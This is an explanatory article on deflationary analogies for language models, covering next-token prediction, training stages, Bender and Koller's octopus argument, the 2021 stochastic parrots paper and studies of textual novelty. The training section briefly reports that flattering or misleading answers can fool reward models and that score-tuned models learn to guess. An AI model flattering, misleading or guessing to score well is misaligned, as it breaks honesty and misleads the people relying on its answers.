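# Stochastic parrots, autocomplete and blurry JPEGs: deflationary analogies for language models

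## How language models are trained, and what a deflationary analogy claims

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text and can use them to generate text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since about 2020, sceptics have tried to explain these systems by comparing them to something simpler. These comparisons are deflationary analogies, because anyone who accepts one lowers their estimate of what the model is or can do.

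The comparison with phone autocomplete has no single author and was already common in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced the parrot in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which describes a language model as stringing words together by probability, without reference to meaning. In February 2023, the writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the Web. JPEG is an image format that saves space by discarding detail. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the parrot and the JPEG began with a limited scope, and that people later reused them as general accounts of the technology. How well each analogy fits depends on how the models work and how developers train them.

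### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Common English words are mostly one token each, while words in other languages split into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

Next-token prediction means estimating which token comes next, given the tokens so far. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text begins "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15, with the rest spread over other tokens. To generate text, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.44 selects "all", a number between 0.44 and 0.77 selects "the", and so on. If the draw selects "all", the program appends it and runs the model again on the longer text, where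 "the" now has a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17. Repeating these steps can produce a whole essay, one token at a time. The parrot is called "stochastic", which means involving chance, because of the random draw.

### Counting words and computing with them

The simplest way to get such probabilities is to count. In *N-gram Language Models* (2026), another chapter of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin take the words "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" and ask how likely "blue" is to follow. One could count how often the phrase occurs in a large body of text, count how often "blue" comes next, and divide. But people invent new sentences all the time, and even the entire Web is too small to give reliable counts for strings of that length. An n-gram model, named after a sequence of n words, therefore looks only at the last few words. A bigram model looks at one:

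P(next word | previous word) = count(previous word followed by next word) / count(previous word)

A simple language model can estimate the probability of a word by counting how often it follows the word before it. In 9,332 sentences from a system that answered questions about restaurants in Berkeley, "I" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so "want" gets a probability of 0.33 after "I". Most pairs of words never occur in the collection, and counting alone gives them a probability of zero. Text from such a model is coherent for a few words at a time. For example, a model that counted three-word sequences in Jane Austen's writing produced "with a smile of associating and now and then I bowed".

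GPT-3 and its successors are instead neural networks, large arrangements of simple computing units whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Training adjusts these vectors until words with similar uses are near one another, so that "sweet" is closer to "honey" than to "soup". Successive layers then recombine the vectors, using preceding text that may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, and the last layer produces the probabilities for the next token. The network can give a sensible probability to a sentence that nobody has written before, because it calculates with learned internal states in which a new sentence can resemble old ones.

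Interpretability research examines those internal states to find out how a model produces its outputs. Jurafsky and Martin cite work from 2020 in which some components of a network linked direct objects to their verbs and others linked "her" back to an earlier "she", although nobody had programmed these rules of grammar into the network.

Bender and colleagues put n-gram models and neural networks in one class because developers train both to predict sequences, and say they differ in the amount of data and the reach of their applications. This is correct about the training objective, but the mechanisms have much less in common. Much of the dispute over the analogies is about whether the objective or the mechanism determines what a model can do.

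### From predictor to reasoning model

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers feed the network a huge body of text, much of it from the Web, and have it predict each token from the ones before. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next would have scored higher. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. In the example above, the penalty is 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 1.90 if it continues with "your".

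To reduce the penalty over trillions of tokens, a model has to learn more than grammar. To complete "The square root of 4 is", it needs either some arithmetic or a stored copy of the answer. Jurafsky and Martin also give a sentence about roses, dahlias and peonies, which is easier to complete if the model has learned the category of flowers. Models learn prejudices the same way. A model trained on text where "The professor said that he" appears often enough will associate professors with men.

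The result is a base model, which only continues text. *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on the later stages of training, calls it "a predictor, not an assistant".

When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity.

Fine-tuning changes how the base model responds. Developers train it on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses. The model still learns to predict tokens, but only those in the response. Developers then collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which one people prefer, and adjust the weights to make answers like it more probable. A smaller neural network often stands in for the human judges, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that flattering or misleading answers can fool it. People can also prefer false answers. In one pair that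 Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the preferred answer to a question about ketchup contains the claim that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies".

Reinforcement learning scores a model's own outputs and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers now apply it to problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a detailed account in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a base model, skipped the demonstrations, and had the model write 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded correct final answers and adherence to a set format, and ignored how the reasoning went. The researchers then compared each answer's reward with those of its group:

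advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, and the other 12 score 0, the mean is 0.25. The correct answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and the algorithm makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, with passages that checked earlier steps or tried another approach, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" often. The model had no worked solutions to imitate at this stage. But the base model had already been trained on a great deal of human writing, and a reward can only strengthen attempts that a model sometimes produces.

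A reasoning model is a language model that has learned in this way to work through a problem at length before answering. It still produces one token at a time, but this later training favours text that ends in a right answer instead of the likely continuations of existing text that pretraining favours.

None of these stages has eliminated hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models produce. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave three different dates, all wrong. They attribute hallucination partly to facts that follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays. They also attribute it to grading. Most tests give a point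 for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who tune models for high scores end up rewarding guesses. Their analysis applies to any system that developers fit to the distribution of a body of text, whether or not it predicts word by word, so it does not tie hallucination to autocomplete in particular.

### What has changed since GPT-3

When the parrot paper appeared in March 2021, GPT-3 was the largest well-known model, with 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes of training text. Google had described two far less famous systems with more parameters. GPT-3 was first released as a base model. That August, Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) wrote in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that the best models were strikingly fluent but invariably lapsed into incoherence that made them look like stochastic parrots. They also thought that scepticism about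 future models might be premature.

In August 2026, Jurafsky and Martin described models with up to many trillions of parameters, trained on up to tens of trillions of tokens. Developers also connect models to search engines, calculators and other programs, which a model operates by generating the appropriate tokens. Jurafsky and Martin had Claude Opus 5 check the first eight chapters of their textbook for errors, and report that it found a lot. Also in 2026, language models proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

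### The argument in four steps

A deflationary analogy becomes an argument when someone draws a conclusion from it. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. The model is like X.
2. X lacks property P.
3. So the model lacks P.
4. So some hope or fear about the model is misplaced.

X might be a parrot, and P a grasp of what words mean. Up to step 3, this is an ordinary argument from analogy. In the general form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), two things are alike in known respects and one of them has a further feature, so the other has it too. Such arguments can support a conclusion but cannot guarantee it.

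The likeness in step 1 may cover only part of the system. Lin accepts that developers train base models to predict tokens, but objects to treating this as a full description of the deployed product. On a test of genetics questions, for example, a language model with access to scientific databases scored 0.83, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, add that a description can be true but at the wrong level. A language model is also a number cruncher, but nobody describes it only that way, because developers optimised the numbers for predicting words. By the same reasoning, they argue, word prediction is not a sufficient description once developers have optimised the model for answering questions. They compare this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its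 makers started refining it as one. This is a good argument about how to describe the model, but it doesn't establish how well the model answers questions.

Step 2 depends on how X and P are defined, though it seems safe because everyone has some idea of what a parrot cannot do. If "autocomplete" means the feature on a phone, its limits are plain, but it is not much like a reasoning model. A broader definition, covering anything that predicts the next word, does include the model, but then whether X lacks P is the point in dispute. Grzankowski and colleagues hold that a word predictor could, at least in principle, be a user of meaning. P can also be defined in more than one way. Lin distinguishes the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks from embodied, felt human understanding, and a model might have one without the other. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*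 (2024) drops the word "understanding" altogether to avoid a dispute about terms.

Step 3 requires the lack to carry over from X to the model, and whether it does depends on whether the features they share are relevant to it. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* article gives an example of an irrelevant similarity. "Has the same colour as" among swans follows the same formal rules as "is congruent with" among line segments, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent lines gather in groups because swans of one colour do. The philosopher Mary Hesse required a causal connection between the shared features and the inferred one, and no known essential difference between the two cases.

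Careful sceptics argue that a system optimised merely to predict tokens has no goals of its own and no conception of other minds, and so cannot intend to communicate anything. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* reports this argument, which is serious and does not depend on the parrot analogy. *Predictive Minds* (2023) sets out the main reply, that a trained model is distinct from the process that trained it and need not share the nature of the training objective. For many of the properties in dispute, experiments can help decide between these views.

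Step 4 fails if the hope or fear never depended on P. Grzankowski and colleagues remark that if language models were just token predictors, it would be hard to see why they might pose an existential threat (a threat of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control). But this follows only if the danger requires something that a token predictor cannot have. For example, a chess program can win without understanding what winning is. Bender and colleagues treated the absence of meaning as a source of danger. They expected language models to mislead the public and to spread the abuse and prejudice in their training data, because people readily read meaning into fluent text.

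## The octopus thought experiment: can text alone teach meaning?

The parrot paper's claim that language models work without reference to meaning rests on an argument published the year before. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) objected to colleagues who wrote that models such as BERT and GPT-2 "understand" language. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, even in principle.

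By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a text file. People produce these forms for a purpose, perhaps to pass on information, to get someone to open a window or just to be sociable. Bender and Koller call this purpose the communicative intent, and define meaning as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents. M contains every pair (e, i) in which someone can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding an expression means retrieving i from e. Intents always concern something outside language, which may be abstract, like a bank account, or imaginary.

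Expressions also have a conventional meaning, which stays the same from one use to the next. Listeners combine it with what they know about the speaker and the situation. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", for example, the listener has to infer that this means posing with a hand inside a coat. Bender and Koller hold that conventional meaning also connects language to something outside it, since there must be some way to check it against the world.

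Written out, the argument is:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and intents about something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contains only expressions.
3. Expressions alone carry too little information to recover the relation.
4. So a model that learns only from such data cannot learn meaning.

### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate desert islands and send each other messages by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies very accurately. One day O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

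O manages small talk, because small talk only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks B for suggestions. O does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said when A wrote about ropes and nails. A may be satisfied with this reply, but only because A assumes that whoever writes English means something by it. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O does not know what any of this means, and A would now discover the deception if there were time.

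The octopus story resembles John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. Searle assumed that the answers were perfect but denied that they involved any understanding. Bender and Koller go further and predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

Bender and Koller tried the bear problem on GPT-2 in December 2019, phrasing it as a plea to a survivalist. One of the five answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Another was to put the sticks over one's head, which would supposedly stop the heart and take away all fear. GPT-2 also completed "Three plus five equals" with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. They thought it failed because it did not know what the words meant, and wrote that no pure language model could do such sums.

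GPT-3 could do these tasks within a year. *To Dissect an Octopus* (Julian Michael, 2020) reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen gave it several of the prompts used to test GPT-2. It got the arithmetic right and, after some work on the prompt, produced reasonable advice about the bear. Michael doesn't think either trial proves much. GPT-3 may have been recalling the US National Park Service's advice on bears, and GPT-2's task was to continue web text, where a silly continuation can be more likely than a helpful one.

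In 2023, an early version of GPT-4, reportedly trained only on text, gave an answer that is less likely to be recall. Asked to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, it proposed arranging the eggs in a three-by-three grid on the book, then adding the laptop, the bottle and, on the bottle cap, the nail. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, cites this as evidence that the octopus test has been overtaken, and adds that some text-only models can explain how to build a catapult. Strictly, no success can refute Bender and Koller, because they predict failure on some test without specifying which. But the sums and the bear turned out to be poor examples of what such a model could not do.

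### Does the definition decide the answer?

Gyges also objects that the argument is circular. If meaning must involve something outside language, and the training data contains only language, the conclusion follows no matter what the models can do. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) likewise reads Bender and Koller as denying by definition that such systems understand. According to *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), the argument is convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not others.

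Bender and Koller's remarks on translation give the objection some support. Researchers had begun to build translation systems from separate texts in two languages, without any translated pairs. Bender and Koller admit that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their thesis, but they would then conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding. If they can respond this way, it is hard to see what a text-only system could do that would count as evidence against their thesis.

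Bender and Koller defend their definition of meaning as the most general one they could make. They argue that a definition linking sentences only to some deeper grammatical structure would miss a core function of language, which is to convey intents. This is a good reason to care about intents, but there are other established theories of meaning.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend conceptual role theory, on which the meaning of a word comes mainly from how its concept relates to other concepts. For example, a country could make its postage stamps from clear glass, or make them larger than a house, and people would still recognise them as stamps, because a stamp is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. Nobody has considered every possible stamp, so the objects cannot determine the concept. A model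 that learns from text how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery has therefore acquired part of the meaning. On this view, finding out what a model means requires examining how its internal states relate to one another, since its training objective does not determine what it means.

The stamp example works well against the view that Piantadosi and Hill attribute to Bender and Koller, that words get their meaning by referring to objects. It works less well against the definition Bender and Koller give, which is about intents and allows for imaginary things. A model would need intents of its own to meet that definition. Piantadosi and Hill argue that models have intents in one sense, because the models' words express internal states that play conceptual roles. They also think large models probably do some implicit planning. Both claims were tentative in 2022.

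They accept that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like. But people used the word "water" long before anyone knew that water was H₂O, and the word still meant something to them.

Another reply is that a speaker can refer to something without having had direct contact with it. People can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that language models may inherit reference in much the same way, from the texts of that community. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) draws on the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between a word's reference and its sense. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus but present it differently. If meaning includes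 sense, a model may have some of it even without reference.

In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of the language-processing researchers who responded agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### What a model can learn about the world from text

Even if one accepts Bender and Koller's definition, their conclusion needs the premise that expressions carry too little information for a model to learn meaning from them, which is not true by definition. Statistical methods often recover things that nobody has observed directly. As Piantadosi and Hill point out, one can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, because gravity produced them. Similarly, human concepts produced the text that models learn from.

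Bender and Koller support the premise with research on children, who learn words by paying attention to things together with other people. Dutch children who chose to watch German television, for example, did not learn German from it. But a language model is trained on far more words than any child hears. Bender and Koller reply that quantity is irrelevant, because people constantly have new things they want to communicate and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. This is a strong objection to a system that only memorises, but it does not apply to one that learns structure it can use in new cases.

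Michael explains the difference with another version of the thought experiment. Suppose O learns from the messages where every colour word lies on scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of these words mean. It then comes ashore, and A shows it a few examples of light, warm and saturated colours. O can now use "lavender" correctly, although nobody has shown it that colour. Michael concludes that it learned the word partly underwater and partly on land. At the conference where the paper appeared, Bender agreed that a "toe hold" combined with the structure of language could in principle go a long way.

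Several experiments have looked for this kind of structure. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared the similarities between 18 common colour words in three language models with the similarities between the colours themselves. They measured the colours in a space where the distance between two colours matches how different they look to people. With the words placed in standard sentences, BERT's rank correlation reached 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. Shuffling the colours made the correlations non-significant. But fastText, a much simpler method of turning words into vectors, reached 0.23. On a second measure, BERT scored 0.76 and the simpler methods at most 0.72. Text therefore contains some of the structure of colour perception, and much of what these tests detected did not require a large language model.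 *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that the similarity between colours may partly follow how often their names occur together.

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether models could generalise from a few grounded examples. They showed GPT-3 small grids of zeros containing a single 1, each labelled with a compass direction, such as "northeast" for a 1 in the top right corner. The examples covered only part of the compass, such as north, east and northeast, and GPT-3 then had to label grids for south, west and southwest. The colour test did the same with colour names and RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue.

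Since tables of colour codes are common on the Web, GPT-3 might have memorised the answers. Patel and Pavlick therefore repeated the tests in rotated worlds, where "north" might mean east, with every other direction shifted to match. Memorised answers are wrong in such a world, but the relations between the words still hold. They also assigned labels at random, which destroys those relations. The table gives the share of correct first answers for concepts not included in the examples. For spatial terms such as "left" and "top", the researchers swapped opposites instead of rotating the grid.

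| Concepts | True world | Rotated world | Random labels | Guessing among the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial terms | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Compass directions | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Colours | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

GPT-3 did almost as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one, so memorisation is unlikely to explain its answers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes that the natural explanation is a learned representation of the colour space. But accuracy was low, even though the scoring was lenient and accepted "red" for "deep tuscan red". GPT-3 got 60% of the compass directions right when any of three answers could count, and the GPT-2 models did little better than guessing. One can also object that GPT-3 was only matching one form to another, since grids and colour codes are themselves text. Patel and Pavlick acknowledge that text of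 this kind cannot capture complex visual concepts.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether a model's internal activity encodes where places are. They ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 and recorded its internal activity at the end of each name. They then fitted a probe, here a linear formula, to predict latitude and longitude from that activity. On places left out of the fitting, the probe for the largest model explained 91% of the variation in location. For places within New York City, it explained only 36%.

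Some of the geography may have come from the probe itself. If the model recorded only which country a place was in, the probe could have learned where each country lies from the correct answers used to fit it. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore withheld one country at a time. The average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5. The probe put the withheld countries in roughly the right direction, but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own map and that the probe memorises how to convert it into human coordinates. Michael's octopus is in a similar situation, since it knows how the colours are arranged and needs a few examples to attach them to the world.

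Researchers have since found similar correspondences between language and vision. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that word representations from language models can be mapped onto representations from vision models accurately enough to find the right visual concept, and presents this as evidence that text can encode implicit grounding. But if the mapping is fitted using labelled pairs of words and images, those labels supply some grounding too. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) examines another problem, which is that a matching structure may not be enough to make the model's states refer to anything.

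There is also evidence on the other side. *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories*, a LessWrong post, discusses a 2023 experiment on tools, reptiles and amphibians in which people's concepts had a coherent structure and those of language models did not, though the models of that time are now well out of date. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) gives a more general result, based on a mathematical analysis of what any system can infer from text, however much it reads. It finds that systems that learn from forms without their context acquire "provably impoverished" representations of what speakers intend. This supports Bender and Koller's concern about intent, but it is a weaker conclusion than theirs, since an impoverished representation still contains some information.

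### Grounding from images and tests

Bender and Koller accept that a model could conceivably learn meaning from text combined with grounding data, to the extent that the data represents communicative intent.

Bender and Koller's clearest example is the programming language Java. They treat a program's meaning as the function that turns its inputs into outputs. A model that has seen only Java code, they argue, cannot learn how to run it. But colleagues pointed out that public code includes unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller concede that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests. They add that the model's developers would have to equip it to identify and interpret the tests, which would give it partial grounding.

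Michael doubts that the developers would have to do much. If a test states the value of f(x), the model has to work out f(x) to predict that value well. If this is right, ordinary next-token prediction can teach a model something about what programs do, and a large collection of text is not purely form in Bender and Koller's sense.

Developers now give models much more than unit tests found by chance. Gyges points out that leading models since GPT-4 have learned from images as well as text, and that reinforcement learning scores them on whether their code runs and their proofs pass a checker. DeepSeek also rewards its models for correct answers. Gyges argues that such models have access to meaning by Bender and Koller's criterion, and that the original argument applies only to systems trained purely to predict text.

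The case is strongest for programming. If the meaning of a program is what it does, the results of running it are exactly what the text-only model was missing. Images can show a model what "coconut" refers to, which the octopus could not learn, but they reveal much less about why someone mentions a coconut. People's choices between two answers do reflect what they wanted, but each choice gives the model very little information about it.

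In May 2026, Bender replied that image-text models may meet the definition "in an extremely thin way". This seems fair if we compare captioned photographs with the years a child spends talking to other people about things they can both see. But it also makes grounding a matter of degree. The 2020 argument was meant to show, without examining any particular model, that learning meaning was impossible. We need experiments to find out how much grounding a model gets from images and what the model can do with it.

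## The 2021 stochastic parrots paper

Bender and Koller's argument became famous through a March 2021 paper that is mostly about other things. In it, Bender and colleagues asked whether language models can be too big and advised researchers to weigh the costs before building larger ones. The phrase "stochastic parrot" is in the title, but it appears only three times in the ten pages of the main text, including once in a section heading.

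### What the paper argues

Bender and colleagues' first concern is the environment. They cite an estimate that training one translation model, along with an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. They ask whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, to bear the environmental harm of English models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi, their own language. The estimate was far too high. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), most of them at Google, calculated in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that the search had emitted 3.2 tonnes, though the argument about who is harmed and who benefits does not depend on that figure.

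The next concern is that the people who write the Web's huge volume of text are not a representative sample. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men. Filtering can make the data even less representative. The makers of one large collection threw out every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual, which must also have removed pages by and for gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues warn of "documentation debt", where a collection that nobody described at the start becomes too big to describe later. They recommend collecting only as much text as one can document, but developers have since collected more than they can document.

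Bender and colleagues then discuss wasted research. About 26% of the papers sampled from three language-processing conferences since 2018 cited BERT, and much of this work measured how well such models did on tests of understanding. Bender and colleagues thought the models were doing well on these tests without understanding language. In a well-known example from Niven and Kao's *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), BERT scored 77% on a test of reasoning about arguments, close to the score of untrained people. It was relying on words such as "not", which happened to occur more often in correct answers. When Niven and Kao balanced these words across correct and incorrect answers, BERT did about as well as guessing.

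Bender and colleagues introduce the parrot only after this, along with the harm that fluent text can do. In one of their examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". In another, extremists could fill a message board with generated posts so that a recruit believes many people share his views. In both cases, readers mistakenly assume that the text is the words of a person who is accountable for it.

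In *Unsafe AI for Education*, Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025) discuss the paper's omissions in an interview recorded in 2024. Bender says it left out how other people's work is taken for training and how the workers who label data are treated. She also recalls that she and her co-authors felt they were on "thin ice" with the parrot metaphor. In late 2020, most language models were components of transcription or translation systems, and the authors doubted that people would want much machine-written text.

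Gyges thinks the paper should have been at least two papers, one raising valid ethical concerns and the other making the claim in the title. This is fair for the sections on energy and data, whose arguments would hold even if models understood language. The section on fluent text is harder to separate from the title's claim, because it depends on readers crediting a system with more understanding than it has.

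### The dispute at Google and the spread of the phrase

Gebru and Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020, Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. Gebru asked the company to explain its objections, and wrote that otherwise they could agree on a date for her to leave. On 2 December, Google replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru says the company fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant research, including work on making models more efficient. Dean later co-wrote the paper that corrected the carbon estimate.

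Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of moving confidential documents out of the company. The published paper lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". Slides from a 2022 talk by Bender and colleagues also credit Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson as contributors, though they are not named in the paper.

The dispute drew press coverage to the paper three months before it was published. Bender's list of that coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, includes articles from 3 and 4 December 2020.

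Bender coined the phrase, according to *Phrase*, a 2022 post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list by Garson, who reports having asked her. The philosopher Regina Rini used a similar expression, "statistical parrot", and the computer scientist Stuart Russell referred to "randomized parrots" in an email. English speakers have called the bird a parrot since the 16th century, as Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab* recounts, and soon used the word as an insult for someone who repeats things without understanding them.

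On 4 December 2022, four days after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". In a magazine profile reproduced in Languagehat's *Linguist vs Chatbots*, Bender objects that people do not just spit out words by probability. In the interview with Costello and colleagues, she says Altman was belittling human beings to make bigger claims for the machines. In January 2024, the American Dialect Society voted "stochastic parrot" the AI-related word of 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT" and "LLM".

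### The defining sentence

Bender and colleagues use "stochastic parrot" to describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". This description fits an n-gram model, which joins short sequences it has counted, much better than it fits a neural network.

"Haphazardly" is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the sentence, where the stitching follows "probabilistic information about how they combine". A choice that takes thousands of earlier tokens into account is not haphazard in the ordinary sense. Even chance is optional, since a developer can have the same model always pick the most probable token, and its output is then no longer stochastic.

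Bender has since made the point about chance more strongly. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports a lecture in which she said that correct output is correct "just by chance", and compared asking a model to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers at random. This view has some merit for a base model, because pretraining rewards likely text whether or not it is true. But it is wrong as a claim about accuracy. DeepSeek's model became far better at competition mathematics because its developers rewarded right answers, and a Magic 8 Ball cannot improve in this way.

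The sequences are ones that the model "has observed in its vast training data". If they are single words, this is true of nearly everything anyone writes, but if they are whole sentences, it means the model is copying. Bender rejects the copying interpretation in the interview, where she explains that "stochastic" was there to allow for new combinations, so the model is parroting, "but not verbatim".

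The final part, "without any reference to meaning", rests on the octopus argument, which the paper cites and does not extend.

Bender now thinks the verb "to parrot" is a better source for the metaphor than the noun, because real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives. Near the end of the paper, Bender and colleagues hope to limit the harms of language models "used as stochastic parrots" while keeping the same models for speech recognition. The phrase there describes a way of using a model. In speech recognition, a person supplies the words and the model only helps to identify them. Most later users of the phrase, on both sides of the debate, have instead taken it to describe what kind of thing the model is.

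### Coherence in the eye of the beholder

In section 6.1, Bender and colleagues use a sample from GPT-3 to explain why a language model's output can seem meaningful even if it has no meaning. Given a short prompt about a Russian mercenary group, GPT-3 produced several questions with answers, including a long biography of the group's commander, Dmitry Utkin. The biography stays on topic and gives dates, units and campaigns, but it also includes a seat in the Russian parliament that Utkin never held.

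Bender and colleagues start their explanation with conversation, in which each person has something to convey and keeps track of what the other knows and is probably thinking. Readers of a stranger's text likewise form a rough picture of who wrote it and what that person takes for granted, and they use the picture to fill in what the words leave out. People cannot easily stop doing this when a machine produced the text. Bender and colleagues therefore argue that readers supply the coherence they find in such text, and that their sense of having understood someone is an illusion.

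The psychological part of this argument is convincing, and most people who have used a chatbot will recognise it. But readers also fill in gaps when a person wrote the text, so the fact that they do it cannot show whether a text has any organisation of its own. Some output can also be tested without a reader's interpretation, as when a computer runs a program or a proof checker verifies a proof. If a long program works, its parts fit together in a way that no reader supplied. In 2021 there was little output of this kind to consider.

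Bender and colleagues write that a language model has nothing it means to communicate, and that it produces text without "any model of the world" or any idea of what its reader is thinking. They say it could not be otherwise, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, a sympathetic line-by-line reading of the passage, notes the easy rebuttal that much of the Web consists of people sharing thoughts with listeners. He answers that the data keeps the form of this sharing without the intent, just as a dog can go to church but cannot be Catholic. He finds the claim about the reader's state of mind the hardest to accept, since developers tune models at length to suit an imagined reader.

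A footnote in the paper suggests testing for communicative intent by asking whether the system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Accountability is a sensible thing to demand of a company, but it is an odd test of what goes on inside a model, because a change in the law could make the company liable for every sentence the model produces without changing how the model works.

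### How much generated text is new

Researchers can check the claim about stitching by comparing generated text with the training data. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2023) did this in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?*, using a set of tests they named RAVEN. They counted how many word sequences and grammatical structures in the output of four models, including GPT-2, did not appear in the training data. For comparison, they did the same with human-written text that the models had not been trained on.

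The models were clearly less original than people in small structures, such as a single pair of grammatically linked words, but as original or more so in larger ones, such as the structure of a whole sentence. GPT-2's new text was usually grammatical but quite often had problems with meaning, such as self-contradiction. The models also copied at times, in some cases for more than 1,000 words at a stretch.

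Merrill, Smith and Elazar (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, found a different pattern in text generated by Pythia, a family of models with public training data. Sequences of more than four tokens were new less often in Pythia's text than in human writing, while shorter sequences were new more often. Pythia's text was also less novel when the model was larger or tokens were chosen less randomly. The two studies used different models and collections of text, so neither pattern is likely to hold for language models in general.

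Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) came closest to measuring stitching. In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, they calculated how much of a text they could rebuild from snippets already on the Web. The less they could rebuild, the higher the text scored. Professional authors scored on average 66% higher than language models. Training models to follow human preferences lowered their scores by about 30%, so by this measure the later stages of training made their output more stitched together.

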